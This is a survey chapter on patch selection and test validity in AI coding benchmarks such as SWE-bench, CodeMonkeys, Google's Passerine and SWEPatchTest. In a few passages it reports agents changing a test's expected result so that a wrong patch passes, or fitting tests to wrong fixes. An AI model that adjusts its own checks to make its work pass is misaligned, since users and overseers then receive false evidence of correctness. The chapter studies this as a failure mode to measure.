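In Agentless, the model writes every patch without running it. In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the model runs a test while working on its patch, and each attempt's test later helps judge the patches from all the other attempts. Several of the researchers had worked on *Large Language Monkeys*, and with CodeMonkeys they tried to replace that paper's perfect selector with a real one.

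The system first uses a cheap model to read every Python file outside the test folders, an average of 2.94 million tokens per issue, and pick out the relevant ones. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranks these files, and the system keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to 128,000 tokens. It does this once per issue and reuses the result for every attempt, which keeps the cost of reading to about 15 percent of the total. For 7.4 percent of issues, the selection leaves out at least one file that the reference patch changes.

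The main model then makes ten separate attempts at each issue. Each attempt has two loops.

- In the **testing loop**, the model sees only the issue. It writes a script that should signal failure while the bug is present and success once it is gone. The system runs the script on the original code and shows the model the output, and the model either rewrites the script or approves it.
- In the **editing loop**, the model also sees the project's code. It writes a patch, and the system runs the script on the code with and without the patch. The model can then change the patch, change the script, or approve both.

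Each loop ends after eight rounds at most. The result is ten pairs, each with one patch and one test.

The system first runs every test on every patch, which takes 100 runs per issue. It keeps the three patches that pass the most tests, breaking ties in favor of shorter ones. A third loop then chooses among them. The model receives the issue, the three patches, the files they change and one of the earlier tests, and writes a new test meant to distinguish the patches. The system runs this test on the original code and on all three patched versions. From the output, the model either picks a patch or writes another test, for up to ten rounds.

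The ten earlier tests come from attempts to reproduce the bug, so several different patches may pass all of them. In this last selection loop, the model is given the competing patches and can look for a test input on which they differ.

Ehrlich and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, giving every method the same ten patches per issue. "Test voting" chooses the patch that passes the most of the ten tests. In "model choice", Claude reads the patches and picks one without running anything. The last column shows what share of the gap between a random pick and the oracle ceiling each method closes.

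| Method | Issues solved (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.8 | 0% |
| Model choice | 52.0 | 26% |
| Test voting | 53.0 | 30% |
| Top three by test voting, then model choice | 55.6 | 41% |
| Top three by test voting, then selection loop | 57.4 | 48% |
| Oracle ceiling | 69.8 | 100% |

The gap is 24.0 points (69.8 − 45.8). Test voting closes 7.2 points of that gap (53.0 − 45.8), or 30 percent, and the full method closes 11.6 points (57.4 − 45.8), or 48 percent.

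Test voting and model choice are only one point apart, or about five issues, which is too few to tell from this experiment which is better. It is clearer that they work better together. Claude chose better from three patches that had done well on the tests than from all ten, and the combination beat test voting alone by 2.6 points. Writing new tests added another 1.8 points, or about nine issues.

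The whole run cost about $2,290, or $4.58 per issue. The final selection accounted for only 6 percent of this, compared with 60 percent for writing the patches and 19 percent for writing the tests. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried spending the same money on fewer attempts with more rounds in each, or on more attempts with fewer rounds. Beyond the first few rounds and attempts, setups with similar costs had similar oracle ceilings, but they are not equally good in practice because more attempts also mean more patches to choose from.

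CodeMonkeys doesn't use the project's regression tests, although Agentless had shown a small gain from them. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks another feature can therefore pass all ten generated tests. Ehrlich and colleagues list this as a limitation of the system.

The selection loop did less well on patches from different systems. The researchers combined CodeMonkeys' final patches with those of the four leading systems on the benchmark at the time, giving five patches per issue. A random pick would have solved 60.9 percent of issues, and a perfect selector would have solved 80.8 percent. The best single system solved 62.8 percent. The selection loop reached 66.2 percent, closing 27 percent of the gap between random and perfect selection. With only five patches per issue, the researchers skipped the test voting that normally serves as the first filter. The patches may also have been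 harder to tell apart, since each system had already picked its own best one.

All of these scores date from January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the preceding six months, which is 11 points above the oracle ceiling of CodeMonkeys' ten attempts. OpenAI also found that many of the remaining problems had official tests that reject correct solutions, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The comparison between selection methods is still useful because they all worked on the same patches, but the shares of 30 and 48 percent come from one 2024 model, and a stronger model would write different tests and make different mistakes.

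### Why the model may change its own test

Ehrlich and colleagues let the model rewrite a test after it has seen its own patch fail, because the testing loop runs the script only on the original code. Some scripts that fail there would fail on any code, even a correct patch.

Suppose the model writes a test for the `initials` function from the first section that expects "A.L." for "Ada Lovelace" written with two spaces. The test fails on the original code, as it should, because the function crashes. It would also fail on every correct patch, because the function returns initials without full stops. If the model couldn't change the test, it would have to submit a patch that fails the test or add full stops to a correct one. The test would also reject all the correct patches in the later vote. If the model is shown the output "AL" next to the expected "A.L.", it may identify the error in the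 test.

The same freedom allows the opposite mistake. Patch C in that example catches the error and returns empty text, so it fails if the test correctly expects "AL". The model may then reason that a badly typed name has no initials and change the expected result to empty text. The incorrect patch now passes the incorrect test, the model approves both, and the loop ends.

A patch's pass on its own test is therefore weak evidence. It also makes little difference to the vote, because nearly every patch should pass the test that the model adjusted to it. The useful evidence comes from the other 90 of the 100 runs, which check each patch against tests from attempts that had no access to it. If only one attempt went wrong in the way just described, its test gives Patch C one vote, and the other nine tests can outvote it. But all ten attempts use the same model and issue text, so several may share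 a misreading, which was also CodeT's weakness.

### Google's separate test writer

One way to keep the tests independent of the patches is to have a different agent write them. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 study at Google did this with BRT (bug reproduction test) Agent. In up to 25 steps, BRT Agent can search Google's code, read files, edit test files and run tests. One Gemini model plans the work, and a second one, trained further on Google's code, writes the tests.

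The researchers ran BRT Agent 20 times on each of 80 bugs that Google employees had reported and fixed. For 85 percent of the bugs, it wrote at least one test that failed on the original code. For 28 percent, at least one of these tests also passed on the developers' fix. An adapted version of LIBRO, an earlier method that asks a model for a test without letting it run anything, did so for 10 percent, mostly because its tests often failed to compile and it had no way to repair them. The researchers told BRT Agent which files the developers' fix had changed, information it wouldn't have for a new bug.

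Passerine, Google's agent for fixing bugs, wrote 20 patches per bug without seeing these tests. Cheng and colleagues then scored each patch *p* by its Ensemble Pass Rate (EPR):

$$\text{EPR}(p) = \frac{\text{number of generated tests that } p \text{ passes}}{\text{number of generated tests for the bug}}$$

Each patch is scored by the share of tests it passes, counting only tests that fail on the original code. For a single bug, this gives the same ranking as the number of passes, because every patch is run on the same tests. But with a rate, a system can set one minimum for all bugs and submit nothing if no patch reaches it.

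The next table shows how well different cut-offs worked. A patch counts as correct if it passes the developers' own reproduction test, which neither agent saw. Precision is the share of chosen patches that are correct, and recall is the share of correct patches that the system chose.

| Patches chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The highest-ranked patch | 0.7 | 0.3 |
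| The three highest-ranked patches | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Patches that pass at least 10% of the tests | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Patches that pass all the tests | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The low recall in the second row is not a problem if the system can submit only one patch, since any other correct patches for the same bug count as missed. In the fourth row, a patch needed to pass only one or two of the tests to have a 90 percent chance of being correct. This makes sense if most of the tests are wrong and fail every patch, so that passing any test is a good sign. Requiring this minimum also works better than always taking the highest-ranked patch, probably because the highest-ranked patch for a bug may have passed no tests.

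The precision of 0.7 is better read as the success rate on bugs for which Passerine had found a correct patch, since it can hardly apply to all 80 bugs. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) had tested Passerine on nearly the same human-reported bugs, and with 20 attempts it produced a passing patch for 25.6 percent of them. If it did about as well here, a selector that had to pick one patch for every bug would be right about a quarter of the time at best.

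Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the tests to Passerine before it wrote its patches. On the 23 bugs for which BRT Agent had produced a test that passed on the developers' fix, Passerine solved 17 with such a test and 13 without. This is a best case, because the researchers needed the developers' fix to know which tests to use. As in CodeMonkeys, giving the agent a test before it writes its patches also makes that test less useful for choosing among them.

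### When the test is part of the patch

Google's later work instead had one agent write both the fix and the test. The engineers who review Passerine's patches had said they strongly prefer a fix that comes with a reproduction test, so Cheng, Tufano and colleagues told the agent to put both in the same patch in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026). They tested it on 120 human-reported bugs in six programming languages, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20 attempts per bug. The agent correctly fixed at least as many bugs as a version that wrote only fixes, and wrote correct tests for at least as many as a version that wrote only tests.

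Choosing among the patches then became a problem. Passerine's selector first discards patches that fail to build, fail existing tests or fail a model's check against the requirements in the bug report. It then groups identical patches, after evening out names and spacing, and submits one from the largest group. In a tie it prefers the shorter patch. This worked for patches that contained only a fix, but it penalised patches with tests in two ways. Two attempts that arrive at the same fix seldom write the same test, so their patches land in different groups. And a patch with a test is longer, so it tends to lose ties. (CodeMonkeys also prefers shorter patches, but its tests are separate scripts and don't add to the length.)

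For example, suppose seven patches survive the filters. Four share one fix but each include a different test, and the other three share another fix and include no tests. The old selector forms four groups of one and one group of three, so it submits the less common fix.

Cheng and colleagues' "ranked" selector groups patches by their fix, ignoring test files, and chooses the largest group. In the example, the groups have four and three patches, so it chooses the group of four. Within that group, it ranks patches with a test first and, among those, picks the shortest. Cheng and colleagues also tried a "dual-level" selector, which separates patches with the same fix by whether they include a test, and another that rejects every patch without a test.

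In the results below, a fix is correct if it passes the developers' test, and a test is correct if it fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix. Recall here is the share of bugs for which the selector chose a suitable patch, counting only bugs that had at least one.

| Selector | Correct fix: precision | Correct fix: recall | Fix and test both correct: precision | Fix and test both correct: recall |
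|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old selector | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Dual-level | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ranked | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Reject patches without a test | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The ranked selector doubled the share of chosen patches in which both the fix and the test were correct. It barely changed the quality of the fixes, and its recall for correct fixes fell by five points. Rejecting every patch without a test gave the best precision for patches with a correct fix and a correct test, but discarded many correct fixes that had no test. The researchers preferred the ranked selector for production because Google wants a patch with both a fix and a test where possible, and a correct fix on its own otherwise.

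Unlike CodeMonkeys, these selectors run each test only on the original code and on the patch it came with. In the study, when the agent could choose the order of its work, 18 percent of all its patches had a correct fix, as did 24 percent of those that included a test. Among patches whose test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's own fix, 44 percent had a correct fix. Part of this increase could come from easy bugs, for which the agent tends to get both the fix and the test right, but the researchers found that such tests also helped to pick out correct fixes among the patches for a single bug.

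Requiring the agent to write the test before the fix helped slightly. Among patches whose test failed before the fix and passed after it, 48 percent had a correct fix when the agent had to write the test first, compared with 43 percent when it had to write the fix first. A test written before the fix can't repeat the fix's mistakes, although the agent was free to revise the test later. When neither order was required, the agent started with a test in only a quarter of the attempts that edited any file.

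Cheng and colleagues also read 63 failed attempts. In some, the agent had fitted the fix too closely to its own test, so it failed the developers' test. In others, the agent had written the test to match a wrong fix and stopped checking once the test passed. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a test, used it to check the fix, and then deleted it as a temporary file before submitting the patch.

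## How do researchers decide whether the chosen patch is correct?

In nearly every experiment on patch selection, researchers count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. For example, CodeMonkeys' score of 57.4 percent is the share of issues for which its chosen patch passed them. But official tests, like generated tests, can pass an incorrect patch or fail a correct one.

SWE-bench takes its official tests from the change in which the project's developers fixed the bug. The developers wrote those tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. If the developers had tested `initials` only on "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces, the benchmark would count Patch A as correct. If they had moved the splitting into a new function, `split_name`, and tested it directly, Patch B would fail because it lacks that function, even though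 it returns the right initials.

### Official tests that accept wrong patches

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added generated tests to the official ones to find wrong patches that had passed. The patches came from coding agents' submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. For each task, GPT-4o read the issue, the official tests and parts of the project's code, chose where new tests should go, and wrote them in 61 separate samples. The researchers ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. If the results differed, two of them read the code and decided whether the official tests had missed something.

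One of the wrong patches was for seaborn, a plotting library. Its function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the patch was supposed to make it handle missing data. The official test blanks out whole rows, so x and y are always missing together. The agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, which works in that case. But if only an x value is missing, the two lists end up with different lengths and the function raises an error. A generated test with one missing x value exposed the fault.

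Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a total of 36 tasks because some are in both sets. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. The researchers also found errors in the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes caused it to record other text as the name of a test. After correcting both problems, they counted 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly marked as correct, 169 of them on Verified. The true number is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed and finds only faults that GPT-4o happens to write a test for.

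Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's whole test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed the whole suite.

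A tool called PatchDiff looks for faults that no developer test covers. It gives GPT-4o-mini both the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times on each patch and discards any test whose results vary. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 percent of the passing patches.

A difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, because the issues don't specify the behaviour in which the patches differ. From these results and the full test runs, they estimated that 11 percent of all passing patches are wrong, and that counting them as correct inflates the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract, 6.4 in the body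 of the paper). They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong in this estimate.

In one example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with ordinary coordinates crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was switched off. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash and passed the official tests, but it also made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. The generated test tried to create such a point.

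A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate of wrong patches. In it, a model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that existing tests didn't run. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

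Some of that 20 percent may be correct patches, because the model saw the reference patch while writing the tests and could write tests that required its particular details. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation. They found 53 tasks with new tests that required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests.

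Even the paper's leading example is debatable. In a Django task, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The 25 patches in question skip the conversion, so they fail if the password is a number. The issue, as the paper summarises it, is about how Django starts the PostgreSQL client and doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the patches are wrong only if a careful developer should have thought of that case.

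### Official tests that reject correct patches

A single input can show that a patch is wrong even if the patch passed the tests. A failed test is weaker evidence that the patch is wrong, because the test itself may be wrong, so someone has to compare both with the issue.

OpenAI had engineers do this for part of SWE-bench Verified, as it reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks:

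- In 35.5 percent, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is about making pylint's diagram tool read Python type hints. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working patch without that function fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests check behaviour that isn't in the issue. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but the developers had fixed three at once and the official tests cover all of them.
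- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 percent of the 500 would be faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that used each task's instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Only those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In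 the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30 percent.

"Broken" tasks here include those with weak tests or misleading instructions, as well as those with overly strict tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review. A model can also pass a broken task. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3 percent, even though only 72.6 percent of tasks remained after removing those the agent review judged broken.

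### Measuring strictness with model judges

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to find overly strict tests without paying engineers to read every task. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the official tests, but not the reference patch or the project's code. Each model had to judge, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the tests would accept every reasonable correct fix that competent developers might write after reading only the description. A 3 or 4 meant that some correct fix would fail. The researchers flagged a task only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

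In one flagged task, a Django form field crashes if someone enters a very large year. The official test requires the result "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A patch could instead return the values the person entered, as the field already does for other invalid dates. This would stop the crash but fail the test.

The researchers measured how often the judges were wrong by using tasks whose tests people had already assessed. The tasks with overly strict tests were 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified after all three annotators objected to the tests, and 75 from Pro that other researchers had later repaired. The tasks with sound tests were 157 from Verified that all three annotators had approved and that at least 90 percent of the top 30 agents had solved, with patches that differed from one another. The researchers used 40 percent of all these tasks to adjust the judges' instructions,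 then tested the final version once on the other 206. The judges flagged 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of those with sound tests. These were fairly clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower. The 4 percent figure comes only from Verified because the researchers had no Pro tasks with tests known to be sound.

On the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23 percent) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35 percent). On average, the top 30 agents solved 31 percent of the flagged Verified tasks and 88 percent of the unflagged ones. This gap could exist because the flagged tasks are harder, so the researchers also changed the tests to see whether failed patches would then pass.

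Claude Opus 5.5 did the editing. It received the task description, the official tests, the reference patch and both judges' explanations, with instructions to loosen only what the description leaves open. It could replace an exact error message with a check on the type of error, for example, or accept a list in any order. The researchers kept an edited test suite only if it met three conditions:

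1. At least one test still failed on the original code.
2. The reference patch still passed.
3. Patches that had passed the original tests still passed.

They then took the top 30 agents' 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the reported problem but broken no regression test. Of these, 61 percent passed the relaxed tests. Weaker tests always let more patches through, so the researchers repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged. They also tried the procedure without showing the model the judges' explanations, and allowed the model to decline.

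| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Failed patches | Share that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen, with the judges' explanations | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen if needed, no explanations | 2,186 | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | Must loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen if needed, no explanations | 417 | 0% |

The 0 percent in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model that declined to change these tests was also one of the two judges that had already called them sound. The 29 percent is a better comparison. Most of those patches came from five tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few from each. In four of the tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. Some of the 61 percent are probably wrong for the same reason,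 so that figure is an upper limit on how many of those patches were correct.

Still, some rejected patches followed the issue more closely than the official test did. In one pylint task, the issue names a standard location for the program's data, but the test requires the cache directory. None of the top 30 agents passed this test, but all 30 passed a relaxed version of it. One of their patches used exactly the location named in the issue.

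### Asking the maintainers

Researchers can also ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept a patch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the official tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. That adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written reference patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers rejected some patches for style rather than behaviour, so this standard is stricter than correctness.

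METR found little sign that the official tests reject valid patches. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed those tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the 23 percent of Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, but 27 issues are a small sample, and the maintainers could reject a working patch for its style. METR also included patches from older models, and the ones that failed may have been more likely to be wrong.

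### When a generated test and an official test disagree

These errors affect how researchers grade generated tests. In the Django date example, suppose a generated test checks only that the field doesn't crash, and a system therefore chooses the patch that returns the entered values. The official test rejects that patch, so the benchmark records a false acceptance, even though the patch fixes the reported bug. If the generated test instead requires the field to return the entered values, the reference patch fails it and researchers count the test as wrong. Both that test and the official one are too strict, because each rejects a patch that fixes the bug. Some of the Agentless scripts that failed with the reference patch may have been too strict in the same way.

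Researchers can reduce the problem by screening the official tests first, as *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does with a model-based audit. Rechecking only the cases where a generated test and the official tests disagree is less reliable. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that this kind of rechecking can only raise a model reviewer's score, because nobody looks for cases where the reviewer and the official tests agree but are both wrong. The same applies to generated tests, so a fair check must also include some cases where the two agree.

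Faulty official tests are also a reason to be cautious about small differences between selectors, such as the difference between test voting and model choice in CodeMonkeys. Both methods chose from the same patches, but the tests' errors cancel out only if they affect both methods equally.

Training or tuning a selector on official results carries a further risk. In the pylint diagram task, only patches that define `get_annotation` can pass, so a selector trained on the results would learn to prefer that name. OpenAI saw a related effect when GPT-5.2 was used to write patches. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A selector based on such a model could also recognise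 the expected patch from memory, and its score would then overstate how well it would choose a fix for a new bug.

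## How often do generated tests accept the right patches and reject the wrong ones?

Researchers usually grade a generated test by whether it is fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails on the original code and passes once the reference patch is applied. SWT-Bench applies this check to tasks adapted from SWE-bench, in which the model receives the issue and the original code and writes tests instead of a fix. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the official tests did not pass reliably even with the reference patch. Some timed out, for example, and others relied on web requests that sometimes failed. Most of their experiments used SWT-Bench Lite, a subset of 276 issues.

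In 2024, few generated tests met this standard. The table shows results for several methods, all using GPT-4, as percentages of the issues in Lite. SWE-agent is a coding agent designed to fix bugs. The last row shows a version of it instructed to run its tests before submitting them.

| Method | At least one test fails on the original code | Tests reproduce the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 55.4 | 9.4 |
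| LIBRO, best guess from five tests | 60.1 | 14.1 |
| SWE-agent | 48.2 | 15.9 |
| SWE-agent, running its tests | 46.4 | 18.5 |

A system working on a new bug can observe only the first column. Even when at least one of the best method's tests failed on the original code, the tests reproduced the issue only about 40 percent of the time (18.5 / 46.4). For LIBRO, the share was under a quarter. Many of the unsuccessful tests probably never reached the faulty code. When the best method reproduced the issue, its tests ran 69 percent of the lines the reference patch changes, compared with 18 percent when it did not.

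Mündler and colleagues also used the tests to filter fixes. SWE-agent wrote a fix and some tests for each issue, and they kept the fix only if it passed all the tests, including one that had failed before the fix. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8 percent were correct, more than twice the share among all of SWE-agent's fixes. However, the filter discarded four out of five correct fixes.

Another result in the paper helps explain the low recall. SWE-agent correctly fixed 50 of the Lite issues and reproduced 44, but only 7 issues were in both groups, close to the 8 expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Most of the correct fixes therefore had no valid test to pass. If the filter started from the same 50 correct fixes, it kept only about 10 of them, along with 11 wrong ones, so the 47.8 percent figure is a rough estimate. The experiment also had only one fix per issue, so the tests were used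 to decide whether to submit that fix, not to choose among several.

### How high the scores are now

*ReProAgent* (2026) reports that its test-writing agent scored 70.30 percent on SWT-Bench Verified, which appears to be the best published result. The best earlier system in its comparison scored 62.4 percent. A March 2026 copy of the SWT-Bench leaderboard lists 89.1 percent for Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen, but this is probably a score on SWT-Bench Lite, because the older entries in that table match Lite results. ReProAgent scored 58.43 percent on Lite.

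A similar benchmark, TDD-Bench Verified, has 449 tasks and uses the same fail-to-pass check. (TDD stands for test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code.) *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that models generally perform consistently on the two benchmarks, despite small differences such as SWT-Bench sometimes running whole test files where TDD-Bench Verified runs only the relevant tests.

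Both of those benchmarks cover only Python. On *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which covers several languages, the best combination was the agent MOpenHands with the model Claude Sonnet 5, which reproduced 57.94 percent of the issues. The best agent varied by model, and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with a different one, at 40.00 percent.

An agent that writes a valid test in one run may not do so in the next. On Microsoft's *Test Generation* benchmark, which uses AL, the language of the company's business software, GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid test 60.4 percent of the time on average. It scored only 37.6 percent on pass^5, which usually requires success in all five runs.

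These scores come from agents whose whole task was to write the tests. When a repair system writes many tests as one step in fixing a bug, a smaller share may be valid. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of valid tests for a system that first rewrites the issue as a detailed list of requirements, then generates a patch and ten test scripts from that list. Each script contains reproduction and regression tests. If the patch fails any script, the system revises the requirements, the patch and the scripts, for up to four rounds.

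The researchers counted a script as correct if its reproduction tests failed without the reference patch and passed with it, and its regression tests passed both with and without it. They used 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, and the Pro tasks were all in languages other than Python. The table gives the percentage of correct scripts. "Plain prompt" means the model wrote the scripts without the requirements.

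| Benchmark and model | Plain prompt | REAgent, round 1 | REAgent, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 | 26.2 | 46.0 |
| Lite, Qwen-Plus | 15.1 | 22.1 | 56.1 |
| Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| Verified, Qwen-Plus | 13.3 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
| Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Pro, Qwen-Plus | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.0 |

The requirements and the revisions helped in all six cases, but after four rounds most scripts were still incorrect in five of them. The figures don't separate scripts that fail on the reference patch, which suggests that they are too strict, from scripts that pass on the original code, which means that they missed the bug, because both count as incorrect.

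### Why one correct patch is not enough

A fail-to-pass test has rejected one wrong program, the original code, and accepted one correct program, the reference patch. These two results are little evidence of whether the test will give the right result on the other patches a selector has to compare.

A test can meet the standard and still make either mistake, as the `initials` function shows. Suppose Patch B, which handles any number of spaces, is the reference patch. Test 1 is then fail-to-pass, but it also accepts the incomplete Patch A. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes this risk for real bugs, where a valid fail-to-pass test may cover only one form of the problem and lead the agent to a partial fix.

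Now suppose another test calls the function on a name made up only of spaces and expects an empty string. The original code crashes and Patch B returns an empty string, so this test is also fail-to-pass. But the bug report doesn't cover this case. Another correct patch might respond with a clear message that the name is missing, and the test would reject it.

Researchers can check whether tests are too lax by running them on patches known to be wrong. *SWE-Mutation*, a 2026 benchmark by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, uses mutants, which are programs with deliberately introduced faults. According to *SWEPatchTest*, coding agents created the mutants for 800 tasks in ten languages. A good test should fail on every mutant. Older research has found that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, although mutants don't represent every type of fault.

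However, mutants can't show whether a test is too strict. In the example above, the test that requires an empty text would do well on a benchmark of mutants, because it passes on the reference patch and the benchmark doesn't penalise it for rejecting other correct patches. To detect such tests, SWEPatchTest collects many correct patches for each task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Correct patches besides the reference | Incorrect patches |
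|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench | 1,983 | none | none |
| TDD-Bench Verified | 449 | none | none |
| SWE-Mutation | 800 | none | 2,636 |
| SWEPatchTest | 619 | 27,749 | 54,830 |

### How SWEPatchTest works

The researchers, from Baidu and two universities, started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. They narrowed these to 619 in ten programming languages and collected the patches in four steps.

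1. **Check the official tests.** A model read each task's issue, reference patch and official tests, and scored the tests from 0 to 100. Tests lost points if they were weak or depended on details of the reference patch. Only tasks that scored at least 80 stayed in, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The model's check removed 37 percent of the Pro tasks, close to the 35 percent that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as too strict, although this check also removed tasks with weak tests.
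2. **Remove the easy tasks.** Several test-writing systems tried each task, and the researchers dropped those for which the systems consistently wrote fail-to-pass tests.
3. **Collect patches.** The candidates came from coding agents running 23 models from seven families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A patch went into the correct pool if it passed the official tests and into the incorrect pool if it failed them.
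4. **Remove near-duplicates.** The researchers discarded patches whose text closely resembled another in the same pool and kept at most 128 per pool, chosen to differ as much as possible. This left an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

Correct patches for the same bug can look very different. In one task from the Redis database, a script can write a large number in scientific notation, but the command that receives it accepts only ordinary digits. One correct patch changes the code that passes numbers out of scripts, and another changes the number-formatting library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but a test that looks for a call to a particular function could reject one.

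For each task, the system under test writes a set of tests, and the researchers run the set unchanged on the original code, the reference patch and every patch in the two pools. The set accepts a patch only if all its tests pass. It rejects a patch if at least one test fails because of the program's behaviour and fails again when rerun. A timeout or a broken environment counts as neither acceptance nor rejection, so a system can't improve its score with tests that don't run.

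The benchmark reports four rates:

- **Reference recognition** is the share of tasks on which the tests meet the fail-to-pass standard.
- **Wrong rejection** is the share of incorrect patches that the tests reject.
- **Correct acceptance** is the share of correct patches that the tests accept.
- **The joint rate** is the share of tasks on which the tests recognise the reference patch, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one.

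The researchers compute wrong rejection and correct acceptance for each task and then average over tasks, so a task with many patches counts no more than one with few. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the tests for task *i* recognise the reference patch and 0 otherwise, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of incorrect patches they reject, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the share of correct patches they accept, the joint rate over *N* tasks is

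$$\text{JVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g_i = 1 \,\wedge\, w_i = 1 \,\wedge\, c_i = 1\right]$$

The bold 1 stands for 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. (The researchers also used these measures to select training examples for a test-writing model.)

### What SWEPatchTest found

Most of the models ran in their developers' own coding agents, such as Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for the Claude models. The results below are percentages, and the dash marks a rate that the paper doesn't state in its text.

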